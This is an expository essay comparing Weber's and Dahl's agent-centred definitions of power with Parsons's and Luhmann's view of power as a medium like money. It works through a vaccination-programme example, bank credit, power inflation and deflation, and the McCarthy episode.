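# Power as a circulating medium in Parsons and Luhmann, compared with formal measures of an agent's power

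## Power held by agents and power circulating in a society

Social scientists usually describe power as something one party has over another, such as an employer over staff or a government over a population. In the second half of the twentieth century, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann instead treated power as something closer to money, which circulates among many people and works only as long as a whole society keeps accepting it. Computer scientists who study artificial agents have since returned to the first description and written formulas that assign an amount of power to one agent in one situation.

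An ordinary act of government is a fair test of all these accounts of power. A minister of health signs an order for a national vaccination programme. Civil servants write guidance, the treasury releases money, drivers carry the vaccine to clinics, nurses give the injections and parents bring their children. Thousands of people do what the order requires, though hardly any of them have met the minister and many could not name her. One would say she has the power to vaccinate the country's children, although she could vaccinate only a handful of them by herself.

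### Definitions that start from the agent

The classic definition of power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) defines it as the probability that one actor in a social relationship will be able to "carry out his own will despite resistance". Because power is defined as a probability, a minister has it even in a year when nobody resists her. The definition also allows power to rest on almost anything, such as a strong personality, a monopoly, a gun or a law.

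For this reason, Weber found the concept of power too broad for much of sociology and defined a narrower one, *Herrschaft*, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. The English translation, partly by Parsons, renders the term as "imperative control". A bank with a monopoly has power over its customers because it can dictate terms to them, but it has no imperative control. It would have imperative control over other banks if its managers could give them orders, supervise the results and count on obedience whatever the orders contained.

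The minister has imperative control, and Weber's account of ruling large numbers of people fits her closely. A ruler normally needs a staff, a definite group of supposedly reliable people who carry out her general policy and specific commands. Its members may obey from custom, affection, material interest or ideals. Weber thought that even all of these together were too unreliable a basis for rule, and that staff normally also believe in the ruler's legitimacy, meaning her right to command. In a modern ministry this is a belief in legality. Officials owe obedience to an impersonal legal order, and to the minister only as the holder of an office and within its limits, so they could in good conscience refuse an order to repaint her house.

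The American political scientist Robert Dahl wanted a definition of power that researchers could use to compare politicians. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". He gave the example of a man on a street corner who silently commands all drivers to keep to the right, which they would do anyway. The man has no power over the drivers, but a policeman at a crossing who orders them to turn does, because he makes cars turn that would have gone straight on.

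The amount of power someone has is then how far they can shift the chances. Dahl imagined a student who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his teacher doesn't change that chance, so polite requests give the teacher no power over whether he reads it. A threat to fail him in the course raises the chance to ninety-nine in a hundred, and the difference between the two chances is the amount of power the threat gives the teacher. Dahl thought such statements about power were not very informative unless they also named the base of the power (the resources behind it), the means by which the actor uses that base, and the scope, which is the range of things the actor can get the other party to do. The minister's base is her legal authority and her budget, her means is the signed order, and her scope includes what clinics do about vaccination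 but not how nurses vote.

Dahl limited the definition to relations among people, but he counted groups, offices, governments and nation-states as actors. He also required that the attempt to exercise power come before the response. This requirement matters in his example of a company whose officials comply at once with every new policy the president announces. An investigator then finds that the head of the sales department had suggested each policy to the president beforehand. Our minister may be in the same position as the president if she signs whatever her chief medical officer puts on her desk.

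Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, wrote that Dahl's definition may still be the standard one, and called it a simplified version of Weber's. *Studying Power*, on the website Who Rules America?, groups both definitions under "distributive power", which concerns who has power over whom. Both involve a power-holder, whose decision counts, and a power-subject, who is meant to follow it. An investigator using either definition first picks out two parties, then asks what the first can get from the second.

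### The comparison with purchasing power

Suppose the minister resigns. The next morning she has the same will, intelligence and opinion of vaccines, but if she signs a second copy of the order, nothing happens. When her successor signs one, the lorries leave. Dahl could describe this adequately by treating the office as the actor or as one of the minister's resources. Another approach is to look for power in the relations and expectations that connect ministers, officials, nurses and parents, and that enable a society to act.

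Purchasing power is the model for this second description. A woman with a hundred pounds in her purse has purchasing power and knows exactly how much. The notes are useless to her in themselves, but they buy bread because the baker expects the miller to accept them, the miller expects the same of the farmer, and all of them rely on banks and courts that they seldom think about. If those expectations failed, she would still have the notes but could buy nothing with them. Her purchasing power is hers to spend or save, but it exists only within a monetary system that she did not make.

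We can look at the minister's order in the same way. A nurse acts on it because she expects the vaccine to arrive, the health service to pay her, her colleagues to turn up, and others to back the ministry if she refuses. The driver and the clinic manager have their own expectations, some of them about the nurse. The minister draws on all these expectations when she signs the order. On this view, an investigator should first explain how a society comes to have something that ministers can draw on, and only then ask how much of it each minister has.

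### Systems, functions and media

Parsons turned this thought into a theory with the help of three terms: system, function and medium.

A system is a set of parts that depend on one another in regular ways and also depend on their surroundings. In *Socialni sistem in njegova okolja*, the Slovene translation of an essay on social systems, Parsons (1977) explained that he thought in terms of systems because no single regularity can be adequately understood without the whole web of dependences to which it belongs. A *social* system is made of interaction, and individual people are not its parts. In *Action Systems and Social Systems*, Parsons (1971) placed the personalities and bodies of individuals in the environment of the social system. He warned that neither a social system nor a personality is a concrete thing, since the two terms refer to different aspects of the same behaviour. The nurse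 contributes a role to the health service as a social system, which is the set of things that patients and colleagues expect of anyone in her post. Her debts and her private view of the minister lie outside that system, however much they may affect how she works.

Roles belong to collectivities, Parsons's word for groups seen as capable of acting together, such as a state, a firm or an association. He required a definite line between members and non-members, and that some members be expected to do things that others are not, so a ministry or a family counts as a collectivity but a crowd does not. Following the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, he also held that one cannot derive the properties of interaction from the properties of the people who interact. If he was right, a complete description of the minister, the nurses and the parents individually would still leave out something about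 how the programme gets done, possibly including power.

In Parsons's theory, a function is a task that must be performed for a system to keep going. He counted four, which McGraw Hill's textbook summary *Integrative Efforts* describes. Adaptation is coping with the surroundings and altering them to suit the system's needs. Goal attainment is setting and reaching goals. Integration is coordinating the system's parts. Pattern maintenance is renewing people's motivation and the culture that motivates them. Parsons applied this list at more than one level. In human action as a whole, the social system performs the integrating function, alongside culture, personality and the organism. Within a society, the same four functions yield four subsystems: the economy, the polity, the integrative system (which he later called the societal community) and the pattern-maintenance system. These subsystems,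 too, are aspects of what people do, so the polity is wider than the government. A hospital board that sets its aims for the year and commits its departments to them is doing political work in Parsons's sense.

Each of the four has its own medium. A medium, or generalized medium, is a symbol that people accept across many situations for what they can later do with it, rather than for its own usefulness. Money is generalized because it can buy nearly anything on sale, unlike a ticket that is only good for a swim at the baths. Parsons (1963), in *The Concept of Influence*, called money a specialized language and thought the same was true of political power. He used "influence" for a medium of persuasion that lets a speaker convince people without giving them the particular information that would prove the point. For example, parents respond to influence when they take a paediatrician's word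 that a vaccine is safe without looking at the trials.

| Subsystem of society | Function | Medium | In the vaccination programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | Adaptation | Money | The ministry buys vaccine and pays drivers |
| Polity | Goal attainment | Power | The minister's order obliges clinics to take part |
| Integrative system | Integration | Influence | Doctors win over doubtful parents |
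| Pattern-maintenance system | Pattern maintenance | Value commitments | Nurses work late because they believe in protecting children |

The media differ in how one person uses them to get another to act. Someone using money offers an advantage, while someone using power invokes an obligation, and those who refuse can expect a penalty. Influence works by persuasion, and an appeal to value commitments reminds people of what they already believe is right. Parsons's concept of power is therefore much narrower than Weber's. Weber would have called a minister powerful if she could get her way against resistance, even by bribing, charming or shaming the clinics into taking part. In Parsons's terms, she would have used money, influence or value commitments, not power.

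### Parsons and Luhmann

Parsons (1902–1979) had argued with economists from the start of his career, which helps explain why he modeled the other media on money. Beckert (2006) recalls that he published a series of theoretical essays in leading economics journals before his first major book, *The Structure of Social Action* (1937), and that his 1953 Marshall Lectures at Cambridge became the basis of *Economy and Society* (1956), which he wrote with Neil Smelser. Kuenzler traces the theory of generalized media back to that book. Parsons understood money first and then looked for its counterparts in the rest of society.

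Luhmann (1927–1998) trained in law and worked in public administration before he became a sociologist. At the beginning of the 1960s he spent a year at Harvard, where he studied with Parsons. He published his book on power, *Macht*, in 1975, when he was a professor at Bielefeld. According to Christian Morgner and Michael King's introduction to Luhmann's *Trust and Power* (2017), he wanted to answer critics who complained that theorists of political systems neglected power and, by talking so much about the control that systems exercise, threatened to define it out of existence. He had already tried to answer this complaint in two manuscripts, which he left unpublished, apparently because they did not satisfy him.

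Luhmann kept Parsons's idea of generalized media but changed nearly everything around it. Parsons regarded social systems as the theorist's abstractions, built from the interaction of acting units. Luhmann insisted that social systems really exist, and he came to build them out of communications, each of which takes up earlier ones and prepares for later ones. He also dropped the assumption, which Morgner and King find in Parsons, that shared values and norms hold a society together from the outset. Luhmann thought social order was improbable, so the sociologist had to explain how it comes about, including why thousands of strangers would treat one woman's signature as settled and plan their week around it. His answer was that power is a code of communication that makes people likely to accept someone else's choice as a premise of their own.

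The difference between describing a power-holder and describing a medium also matters for machines. Like Weber's and Dahl's definitions, the formulas now used to measure the power of artificial agents begin with an agent. One of them, empowerment, is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into the future state of its surroundings. Another, attainable utility, is the most value that an agent could achieve for a given goal.

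The vaccination programme might also use software to forecast the outbreak, draft the order that the minister signs, divide the doses among the clinics and choose which families get a second reminder. An investigator who starts from agents will ask what this software could bring about, and whether it leads people to do things they would not otherwise have done. One who starts from the medium will ask why a clinic manager treats the software's allocation as binding, in whose name it is issued, and what happens if she refuses it. What does each kind of description show, and does the answer change when AI systems take part in decisions?

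## Parsons's definition of power as a medium like money

By Dahl's definition, the minister has power over a reluctant clinic if she gets it to join the programme, whether by paying it, threatening it or persuading its manager. Parsons objected that this concept makes it logically impossible to treat power as a specific mechanism for changing what others do (quoted in David Baldwin's *Money and Power*, 1971). In *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), he set out to describe that mechanism, which he considered "directly parallel in logical structure" to money.

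The comparison between power and money predates Parsons. In 1927 George Catlin urged political scientists to find a counterpart to money, because he thought their subject could not become a science without a numerical unit. Parsons adopted the idea around 1960, after years of using a different conception of power. He also thought of power as a measure, but he was mainly interested in how something with no use of its own can get people to act.

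### What makes money a medium

In *Sobre el Concepto de Influencia*, the Spanish translation of his essay on influence, Parsons gives the example of a sign that reads "Beware of the dog". A passer-by who has neither seen nor heard a dog takes care because the words, though harmless themselves, stand for something that could bite. A dollar likewise stands for things that people can eat and wear, and its holder can exchange it for them in the right circumstances.

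The linguists Roman Jakobson and Morris Halle distinguished messages, which people send in particular situations, from the code that gives the symbols in those messages their meaning. A written sign, for example, has no effect on someone who can't read its language. Parsons borrowed this distinction and applied it to money. A payment is like a message, and the common scale of value on which people compare a loaf with a bus fare is like a code.

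Money also gives its holder four freedoms. Without money, a farmer who wants to trade her spare eggs for shoes must find a cobbler who wants eggs, and must do so before they spoil. If she can sell the eggs for money, she can choose what to buy from everything on sale, whom to buy it from (unless someone has a monopoly), and when to buy it, because money doesn't rot and costs little to store. She also has much more room to accept, reject or negotiate the terms.

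These freedoms come with a risk. The farmer has given up eggs she could have eaten, and if nobody accepts her money later, she has only the symbol. Parsons pointed out that people who rely on signs run the same kind of risk, since they may be frightened when there is no danger or prepare for a dog when there is a tiger nearby.

Parsons remarked that a few heroic figures have staked everything on the value of money without settled rules to protect them, but a whole market could not work like that. The most basic rule of a market is mutual acceptance. Anyone who pays others in money must also accept money from them, since otherwise money would just be a way of getting something for nothing. The institutions of property and contract add rules about what people may sell (they may not sell other people, for example) and what counts as a valid bargain.

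### The definition, clause by clause

Parsons defines power as a generalized capacity to ensure that the units of a collective organization perform their binding obligations. The obligations must be legitimated by their bearing on collective goals, and if a unit resists, there must be a presumption that negative sanctions will enforce them. This paraphrases the Spanish translation of his definition in Giordano (2020), *La teoría de los medios de intercambio de Talcott Parsons*.

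A capacity is *generalized* when it doesn't depend on one particular threat. Suppose the minister discovers that a clinic manager has falsified his expenses, and uses this to make him open the clinic on Sundays. The secret works only on him, and only while he fears exposure. But her signature works on managers she knows nothing about, just as shopkeepers accept banknotes from customers they have never met.

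This capacity secures the performance of *binding obligations*, which are commitments that others may insist be fulfilled, with a presumption of enforcement if someone refuses. The clinic manager took on such commitments in general terms when he accepted his post. The minister's decision activates them for a particular task, so she doesn't have to offer him anything new.

The obligations belong to the units of a collectivity, which may be people, departments or whole organizations, so power has a limited range. The minister's order, for example, would not bind clinics across the border. Baldwin observes that purchasing power has a limited range too, since an American quarter does not work in a French vending machine.

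The phrase about *collective goals* introduces legitimation, the acceptance that shared norms and collective goals justify a use of power. Vaccinating children serves a goal that the country has adopted through its government, unlike repainting the minister's house. Giordano explains that legitimation is the political equivalent of confidence in a currency. An official accepts an order as valid much as the baker accepts a banknote.

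The final element of the definition is the *presumption of enforcement*. Parsons required only a presumption, so a minister may have power for years without punishing anyone. Parsons also left open who would do the enforcing. A manager who refuses the minister's order can expect a warning, then perhaps a court order or the loss of his post. If everyone knew that refusing had no consequences, the order would amount to a request.

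### The freedoms of a power-holder

The four freedoms in politics are easier to see if we first imagine politics without a medium. In political barter, people offer specific support for a specific decision, as when a village promises its votes to the governing party in return for a bridge. A government that relied on barter would need, for each thing it wanted done, a group that could do it and that wanted something the government could give. Parsons held that a complex polity could not operate this way. Baldwin quotes Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who worked on the analogy with Parsons, on how governments move beyond barter. People give their government general loyalty and trust, to some extent regardless of whether they like each of its policies, and the government takes responsibility for far more than any particular decision.

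Once the minister can draw on general support, she has something like each of the freedoms that money gives its holder:

| Freedom | A customer with money | The minister with power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to ask for | Anything on sale that she can afford | Any measure within her office, such as vaccination this year and water testing the next |
| From whom | Any seller, unless there is a monopoly | Any clinic, department or official that answers to the ministry |
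| When | Now or later, since money keeps | Now or later, since she need not issue every order on taking office |
| On what terms | She can accept, refuse or haggle | She can set deadlines and exemptions within the law |

The match is weakest in the last row. A shopkeeper can turn down a customer's offer and carry on trading, but a clinic manager can't simply decline the minister's deadline, because the order puts him under an obligation. Parsons acknowledged this difference. Money doesn't rank the people who use it, but he described one unit's power over another as a right to make decisions that take precedence over the other's, for the sake of the effectiveness of the collectivity as a whole.

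It is also less obvious what circulates, because a minister who gives an order doesn't hand over an object like a coin. Giordano answers that what changes hands, if anything, is a set of expectations. Parsons counted voting as an exercise of power because an election result obliges even those who voted the other way. The clinic manager is therefore a power-holder, in a very small way, on election day. The new government authorizes the minister, she gives a regional director a mandate, and the director sends an order to the manager, who is now a power-subject. This also involves some mutual acceptance. The minister can expect the manager to follow her orders partly because she will have to leave office if he and enough others vote against her party.

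### Four ways of changing what someone does

To separate power from other ways of getting results, Parsons classified attempts to get another party to act by two distinctions. The first is whether the attempt works on the other party's situation or on their intentions while their situation stays the same. The second is whether it holds out an advantage or a disadvantage to them. Combining the two distinctions gives four types of attempt, each with its own medium.

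| Consequence for the other party | Through their situation | Through their intentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage | Inducement: an offer (medium: money) | Persuasion: reasons why acting would be good from their own point of view (medium: influence) |
| Disadvantage | Coercion: a threat (medium: power) | Activation of commitments: reasons why they could not refuse by their own standards (medium: value commitments) |

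The minister could induce the reluctant clinic manager by offering extra funds for every child he vaccinates. She could coerce him by threatening to withdraw the clinic's licence. She could persuade him with figures on how much illness he would prevent. Or she could remind him of what he promised when he became a doctor. The penalty for refusing would then be internal, because he would have failed by his own standards. The sociologist John Scott finds "activation of value commitments" a strange name for this last approach and suggests "exhortation".

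Parsons considered the social psychologist Herbert Kelman's work the closest he knew to this scheme, but noted that Kelman had not distinguished economic incentives from power, since both secure compliance. Parsons's table separates the two by whether the other party faces an offer or a threat.

Power, like money, works only when the other person can still say yes or no. In the cases at the edges of the table, the other person has nothing to decide. Someone might give a present and ask for nothing in return, or lock a family in the clinic until the nurse has finished, so that they cannot refuse. Parsons called the second case compulsion.

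Each medium lets people use one of these methods far beyond a single encounter. A farmer who offers a neighbour six eggs for an afternoon's help is using inducement without money. By the same reasoning, it must be possible to use coercion without power, and Parsons classes most crude threats this way.

Offers and threats also differ in what the person who makes them must do once they succeed. Suppose the minister promises £1,000 to each clinic that joins the programme, and all 400 join. She now owes £400,000. If she instead threatens a £1,000 fine for each clinic that stays out, and all 400 join, she owes nothing and has no fines to impose. Parsons wrote that a threat sets up an inverse relation between the sanction and the response, so the person who makes it withholds the sanction when the other party complies.

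A failed threat leaves the minister with more to do than a failed offer. If no clinic accepts the offer, she keeps her money, but if none heeds the threat, she has to impose 400 fines and handle the inspections and appeals. If she can't manage that, the managers will take her next threat less seriously. A threat therefore requires the least enforcement when nearly everyone complies. A ministry with a dozen inspectors can keep thousands of obligations in force as long as few people defy it at the same time, which is one reason Parsons went on to compare political leaders with banks that lend out more than they hold.

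### Force as the counterpart of gold

Gold was once money, and people thought a coin's value lay in its metal. As Giordano summarizes Parsons's account, the metal became a reserve for emergencies in modern systems with banks and credit. It suited this role because it lasts, is valuable for its size and is likely to be accepted almost anywhere. Above all, people can use it where there is no institutional order to make them trust banknotes.

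Physical force has the same relation to power. It can deter people who share no laws or goals with whoever uses it, and in an imagined state of nature it would be the most suitable deterrent. In an ordinary ministry it stays in reserve. If a clinic manager disputes the minister's right to give the order, the minister can't get far by repeating it. She has to turn to means that depend less on his agreement: a formal warning, a fine and, in the end, police who remove him from the building.

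As she goes on, these means become more reliable against this one manager but less useful for anything else. The policemen guarding his clinic can't also run it, or get a nurse in another town to notice that a child has a fever. Parsons thought only primitive societies could base their exchange entirely on gold or their politics entirely on force, because neither can coordinate an organization of any complexity.

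A bare threat of force is therefore not power in Parsons's sense. Someone who gets his way by showing that he is stronger is like a customer who pays with a lump of gold. The gold may get him what he wants, but it works through its own properties, whereas a medium works as a symbol. Parsons held to this even where the threatened person already had a duty to comply. Compliance counts as an effect of power only if it rests on a general capacity to invoke obligations, backed ultimately by force.

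### Authority as the code of power

If the minister's order is like a message, it needs a code to give it meaning. Giordano cites Parsons's description of a code as a set of rules for using, transforming and combining symbols. The code of money is property, the rules about who owns what and what owners may do with it. The code of power is authority, the rules about who may make decisions for a collectivity, on which subjects and for whom.

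The minister may sign a vaccination order and a birthday card with the same pen, and nobody at the ministry will mistake the card for an instruction. The same rules explain why her signature loses its effect when she resigns. (Luhmann later used the word "code" more narrowly, for a rule that pairs a preferred value with a rejected one.)

Authority and power are therefore different things for Parsons, although an office usually brings some of both. In a 1966 essay that Baldwin quotes, he wrote that having and using power lets someone carry out the responsibilities "of an office with authority" more effectively. A minister whom everyone expects to lose her job within the month still has full authority over the clinics. Her orders are valid, but managers will find reasons not to carry them out, so she is like someone who has the right to own property but has no money.

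### An exchange with the economy

Parsons's four subsystems of society form six pairs, and the two subsystems in each pair make exchanges with each other. In one exchange between the economy and the polity, people supply a collectivity with services, a resource it needs to exercise power, and receive in return the opportunity to be effective.

A nurse working alone can vaccinate the children she happens to find, with whatever vaccine she can afford. When she joins the health service, she commits her working hours and training to it and accepts that others will decide which clinic she works at. The service can now count on her in its plans. In exchange, she gets a supply of vaccine, patient records and colleagues who must act on some of her decisions. Her opportunity to be effective thus includes a little power of her own. For instance, if she finds a faulty batch, she can order the whole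 clinic to stop using it.

She also gets a wage, but Parsons assigned the trade of labour for wages to a different exchange, between households and the economy. The distinction matters in practice because a ministry could pay a thousand nurses for their labour and still not have a programme. If they all insisted on choosing their own patients and hours, the ministry could not direct their work towards a goal.

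### A tax demand, a robber's threat and an order in a firm

The definition fits a tax demand. The revenue office sends a letter to a shopkeeper its staff have never met, so the capacity is general. As a citizen or resident, he has a binding obligation to pay. The money goes towards goals that the state pursues on behalf of its members, and he knows that a fine will follow if he ignores the letter. The definition still applies if he detests this particular tax, provided that he and people like him broadly accept that the state may levy and enforce taxes.

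The case would be very different if an official in the same office threatened to have the shopkeeper's accounts audited for years unless he paid £500 to the official personally. The letterhead and the threatened penalty might be the same, but no collective goal would justify the payment, and the official would be acting outside his authority. In Parsons's terms, he would be coercing the shopkeeper under cover of an office that gives other people power.

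Suppose a robber with a knife tells a man to hand over his wallet, and the man does. The robber has power under both Dahl's definition and Weber's. Parsons would call this coercion rather than power, because the man had no obligation to hand over his wallet, the two do not act as members of one collectivity, and the robber can make the man comply only while he is within reach of the knife.

The robber may still be a power-subject within a gang. If its members accept the leader's orders as good for their joint business, and expect a beating if they disobey, the leader seems to have power over him in Parsons's sense. The goals need to be collective only within the gang. On this reading, legitimation depends on what the members of a collectivity accept, even if outsiders find the enterprise appalling.

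The order in a firm is a slightly harder case. A warehouse manager tells her packers to stop loading toys and start loading medicines. Parsons would call her decision political, like the hospital board's, because it commits the members of the firm to a goal, although most people would call it economic. The packers' jobs oblige them to follow such instructions, and the manager can dismiss those who refuse. Force is only a remote possibility, since a packer would probably have to be dismissed and then refuse to leave the building before meeting the police, whom the manager can call but does not command.

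She can also use other media. If she offers £50 to anyone who will stay until nine, she is using money. If she asks a packer to fetch her dry cleaning, she is relying on his good nature or his fear, because her authority doesn't cover personal errands. We can be less sure that the packers regard the firm's goals as their own than that citizens regard hospitals that way. Some packers may follow the order only because they need the wage. The fewer who accept that the firm's purposes justify such orders, the less well Parsons's term "power" describes what she is doing.

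### Coercion and consent

Political theorists had long disagreed about whether people obey because they are afraid or because they agree. Parsons thought power involves both fear and agreement, and he included them in his definition as the presumption of enforcement and as legitimation.

Consent and the threat of punishment can coexist because they concern different things. The shopkeeper may consent to a system in which everyone has to pay tax and still prefer not to pay this year's bill. The prospect of a fine gives him a reason to pay it. His consent to the system includes the fines, and he may even want them, since without them he would pay while his competitor across the road did not. Enforcement against a few people thus helps to keep the consent of the many, and that consent keeps enforcement practical because it leaves only a few people to punish.

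This is a plausible account of a reasonably well-run tax office, but it may not settle the general dispute. Giddens (1968), in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*, judged it at least as partisan as the coercion theory it was meant to replace, and objected that Parsons dismissed most of the points at issue as unimportant. The definition also doesn't specify how much of each ingredient is present in a given country, which is what the two sides mostly disagreed about. Where a government jails its critics, people may pay their taxes on time and praise the government, but an investigator will find it hard to learn whether they consider their obligations legitimate.

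## Whether the total power in a society can grow or collapse

Parsons used the example of a bank to argue that the total amount of power in a society is not fixed. He believed that the American political scientist Harold Lasswell and the American sociologist C. Wright Mills both took for granted that it was. The total would be fixed if all power worked like a minister's authority, which passes in full to her successor when she resigns. Politics would then only settle who held how much power.

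### The zero-sum thesis

A relation is zero-sum if one party can gain only what others lose. If power is zero-sum, A can gain power only if B, C and D together lose the same amount. The term comes from game theory, and Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, credits Parsons with bringing it into the literature on power.

The idea that one party can gain power only if another loses it is much older than the term "zero-sum". Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that equal powers, when opposed, destroy one another, so what matters is how far one man's power exceeds another's. The mercantilists, who shaped economic policy in early modern Europe, thought of wealth in the same way and concluded that a nation enriched itself by impoverishing its neighbours. Some later theorists dropped this view of wealth but still held it about power. Read cites Robert Gilpin, a scholar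 of international relations, who accepted that two states can both grow richer but insisted that any power one gains is power the other loses.

In *Power and Society* (1950), Lasswell and his co-author Abraham Kaplan defined power by the threat of severe sanctions where people's interests or values clash. Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a small, privileged and irresponsible class was gathering more and more of the real power in America. He called himself a "plain Marxist". Scott explains in *Parsons's Critique of the Power Elite Thesis* (2017) that Mills meant he treated Marx's ideas as hypotheses to test. Mills considered it plausible that a ruling class dominates capitalist societies, but he didn't think anyone should assume it.

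Parsons saw the United States as a pluralistic liberal democracy and thought Mills had misunderstood it. In a long review in 1957, he also objected to Mills's concept of power. He wrote that Mills treated power only as a means for one group to get what it wants by preventing another group from getting what *it* wants. Parsons replied that power resembles wealth, which somebody has to produce before anybody can divide it.

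Dahl's definition is compatible with both positions. Under it, a teacher who gets a student to read a book he would not otherwise have read exercises power, even if the student is glad of it afterwards. But researchers who applied the definition had to decide what people would otherwise have done, and Read shows that nearly all of them assumed people would follow their own preferences or interests. They therefore looked for power in disputes, where one side wins and the other loses, and were very unlikely to find cases in which both sides gained.

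### How a bank adds to the money supply

Suppose savers deposit £100 in notes at a bank, on the understanding that they can have it back whenever they ask. The banker knows from experience that they won't all ask on the same day. She keeps £20 in the safe and lends £80 to a baker who wants a new oven.

| | Before the loan | After the loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the savers can spend | £100 | £100 |
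| What the baker can spend | £0 | £80 |
| Total | £180 less the loan, or £100 | £180 |
| Notes in the safe | £100 | £20 |

The baker has gained £80 of purchasing power and the savers have lost none. Nobody is richer yet, since the baker owes the bank £80, but people can now spend more between them than they could that morning.

The process can repeat. The baker pays the oven-maker, who deposits the £80. The banker keeps a fifth of it, £16, and lends out £64. If every loan comes back as a deposit and she always keeps a fifth, total deposits approach £500 (100 + 80 + 64 + 51.20 + … = 100 ÷ 0.2), supported by only the original £100 in notes.

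The banker can keep her promise to any one saver but not to all of them at once. If savers ask for £50 the day after the first loan, she is £30 short, even though her books balance. She relies on the savers' trust, on the courts to make the baker repay, and on the baker to sell enough bread to do so.

### Credit in politics

Parsons thought political leaders could do something similar with the support they receive. His argument has three premises:

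1. Banks create money by lending out deposits that remain payable on demand.
2. Voters make general grants of support to a government, which they can withdraw at the next election.
3. Leaders can use influence to commit the collectivity to more than its members are currently demanding.

Parsons concluded that the total power in a society can rise. His first premise is about money, so the argument also depends on his wider claim that power works like money. In this analogy, votes correspond to deposits, and leaders who take on new commitments correspond to the banker.

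Suppose the minister's party won the last election by promising shorter hospital queues. Measles then breaks out in a neighbouring country. The minister persuades parliament and most of the public that the country needs a permanent vaccination service, which hardly anyone had asked for. A new law obliges clinics to report cases within a day and lets nurses see school registers. The minister and the nurses can now get things done that they couldn't before. The voters have given up nothing in exchange, because they can still remove her party at the next election.

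The clinic manager has lost some discretion, because he used to decide for himself what to report and when, and now he must do as the law requires. The minister has gained the ability to have every clinic in the country look for the same disease in the same week. A defender of the zero-sum thesis could say that the minister has simply gained what the managers lost, but no manager had that ability before, and all of them together had it only if they could agree.

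This example shows how new power could arise, but not how much, because Parsons gave no unit for measuring a society's total power. We can't say, for instance, that the voters deposited 100 units and the minister turned them into 180.

In Read's account, such growth starts with a general sentiment that "something ought to be done" and members' readiness to take on new binding obligations. Leaders can then act outside the usual routines. Read reports that a prime example for Parsons was the New Deal, in which the American government greatly expanded its role in the economy during the 1930s. The new obligations presumably have to produce results too, as the baker's oven does. Clinic managers may put up with daily reports for a year or two on the minister's word, but eventually they will want to see fewer children with measles.

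### Where the zero-sum thesis holds

Parsons did allow that power is zero-sum in some circumstances, such as when people are ranked within a single hierarchy. If the minister rules that her chief medical officer's decisions take precedence over the finance director's, the finance director's decisions can't also take precedence over the chief medical officer's. The same is true when the number of posts is fixed. A country still has only one minister of health, even if its health ministry is stronger than it was ten years ago.

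The other circumstance is routine. In an economy with no net new investment, each new loan replaces a repaid one, and one firm can borrow more only if another borrows less. Parsons thought politics could settle into the same circular flow. Officials carry out their usual duties, nobody proposes anything that would need new commitments, and departments compete for shares of the existing power. A minister who wants clinics to vaccinate on Tuesdays must then take that time from another programme.

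The zero-sum thesis is therefore a fair description of many ordinary weeks in government. Even then, as Read notes in summarizing Parsons, everyone depends on power that earlier leaders created. The departments are competing to use clinics that would not exist if the country had never committed itself to a health service.

### Power inflation and power deflation

If leaders can create power as banks create credit, they can presumably also create too much of it. Power inflation occurs when a collectivity has taken on more binding commitments than it can fulfil. For example, a clinic's nurses might be able to work 100 hours a week, with 90 already taken up by the ministry's orders. If the minister adds three programmes of 20 hours each, the clinic has 150 hours of work to do in 100 hours, so an order for an hour's work gets forty minutes on average. Each order accomplishes less, much as each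 pound buys less when prices rise. (Hours measure only this clinic's labour, and wouldn't serve as a unit for the minister's power over, say, the courts.) Managers also learn to choose which orders to take seriously, which weakens later orders further.

Power deflation is a collapse of the trust that let commitments exceed what people could call in at once, and it corresponds to a run on a bank. If the savers all want their notes back, and the banker recovers the baker's £80 before the baker spends it, people end up with £100 between them instead of £180. Nobody has taken the other £80, which existed only as long as the savers were willing to leave their money in the bank.

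Parsons used the example of Senator Joseph McCarthy, who in the early 1950s accused large numbers of officials, and eventually the army, of disloyalty or of sheltering communists. The United States had just taken on enormous commitments abroad, and the communist victory in China and the war in Korea had shaken many Americans. Parsons observed that a government always has a claim on its citizens' loyalty, but normally invokes it in full only in an emergency. The rest of the time, a physicist can be loyal to her country, her family, her friends and her profession without having to rank them.

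McCarthy demanded that people in responsible positions immediately and openly put the nation first, at the expense of every other tie. In Parsons's terms, this was a demand to turn all their commitments into cash. Hardly anyone could meet it, and those who failed came under suspicion, as did people who vouched for them. Leaders whom the public had trusted lost their influence. Since leaders rely on influence to obtain political credit, people also became less willing to grant them power.

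The spiral ended abruptly in 1954, when the public watched McCarthy's conduct in televised hearings on the army and Senator Ralph Flanders protested against him on the Senate floor. Parsons compared this to the pricking of a bubble, after which confidence returned. He took both the spread of suspicion and its sudden end as signs that the country had gone through something like a financial panic.

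The speed of the ending suggests a panic, but a feud between factions can also end quickly when one leader disgraces himself. A supporter of the zero-sum thesis would say that McCarthy gained the power his victims lost, then lost it himself in 1954. Deciding between the two readings would require looking for losses of power that nobody else gained. If a laboratory dismissed its best physicist and then couldn't finish her project, McCarthy did not gain the ability to finish it. If diplomats stopped reporting unwelcome news, the whole government knew less. Such losses would support Parsons even without a unit for measuring power, but he did not document any.

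Parsons's example also ended well, which may make recovery look more likely than it is. *Individuality and Society*, a thesis that discusses his concept at length, argues that an imbalance of power tends to produce greater imbalance. Someone who stumbles will usually try to regain his balance, but he is still much more likely to fall than if he hadn't stumbled. The thesis treats the assumption that societies successfully correct themselves as a major problem in Parsonian accounts of social change. An account of power deflation therefore has to explain separately why confidence returned in 1954. Parsons's comparison with a bubble describes what happened, but it can't be used to predict which panics will stop.

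### Giddens's objection

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens thought Parsons had reached his results by leaving out most of what people fight over. In a 1968 article quoted in *Individuality and Society*, he wrote that decisions made with authority often serve sectional interests and that the most radical conflicts in a society arise from struggles for power. He considered both facts obvious and complained that Parsons's concept meant they were "defined out of consideration", at least as matters of power.

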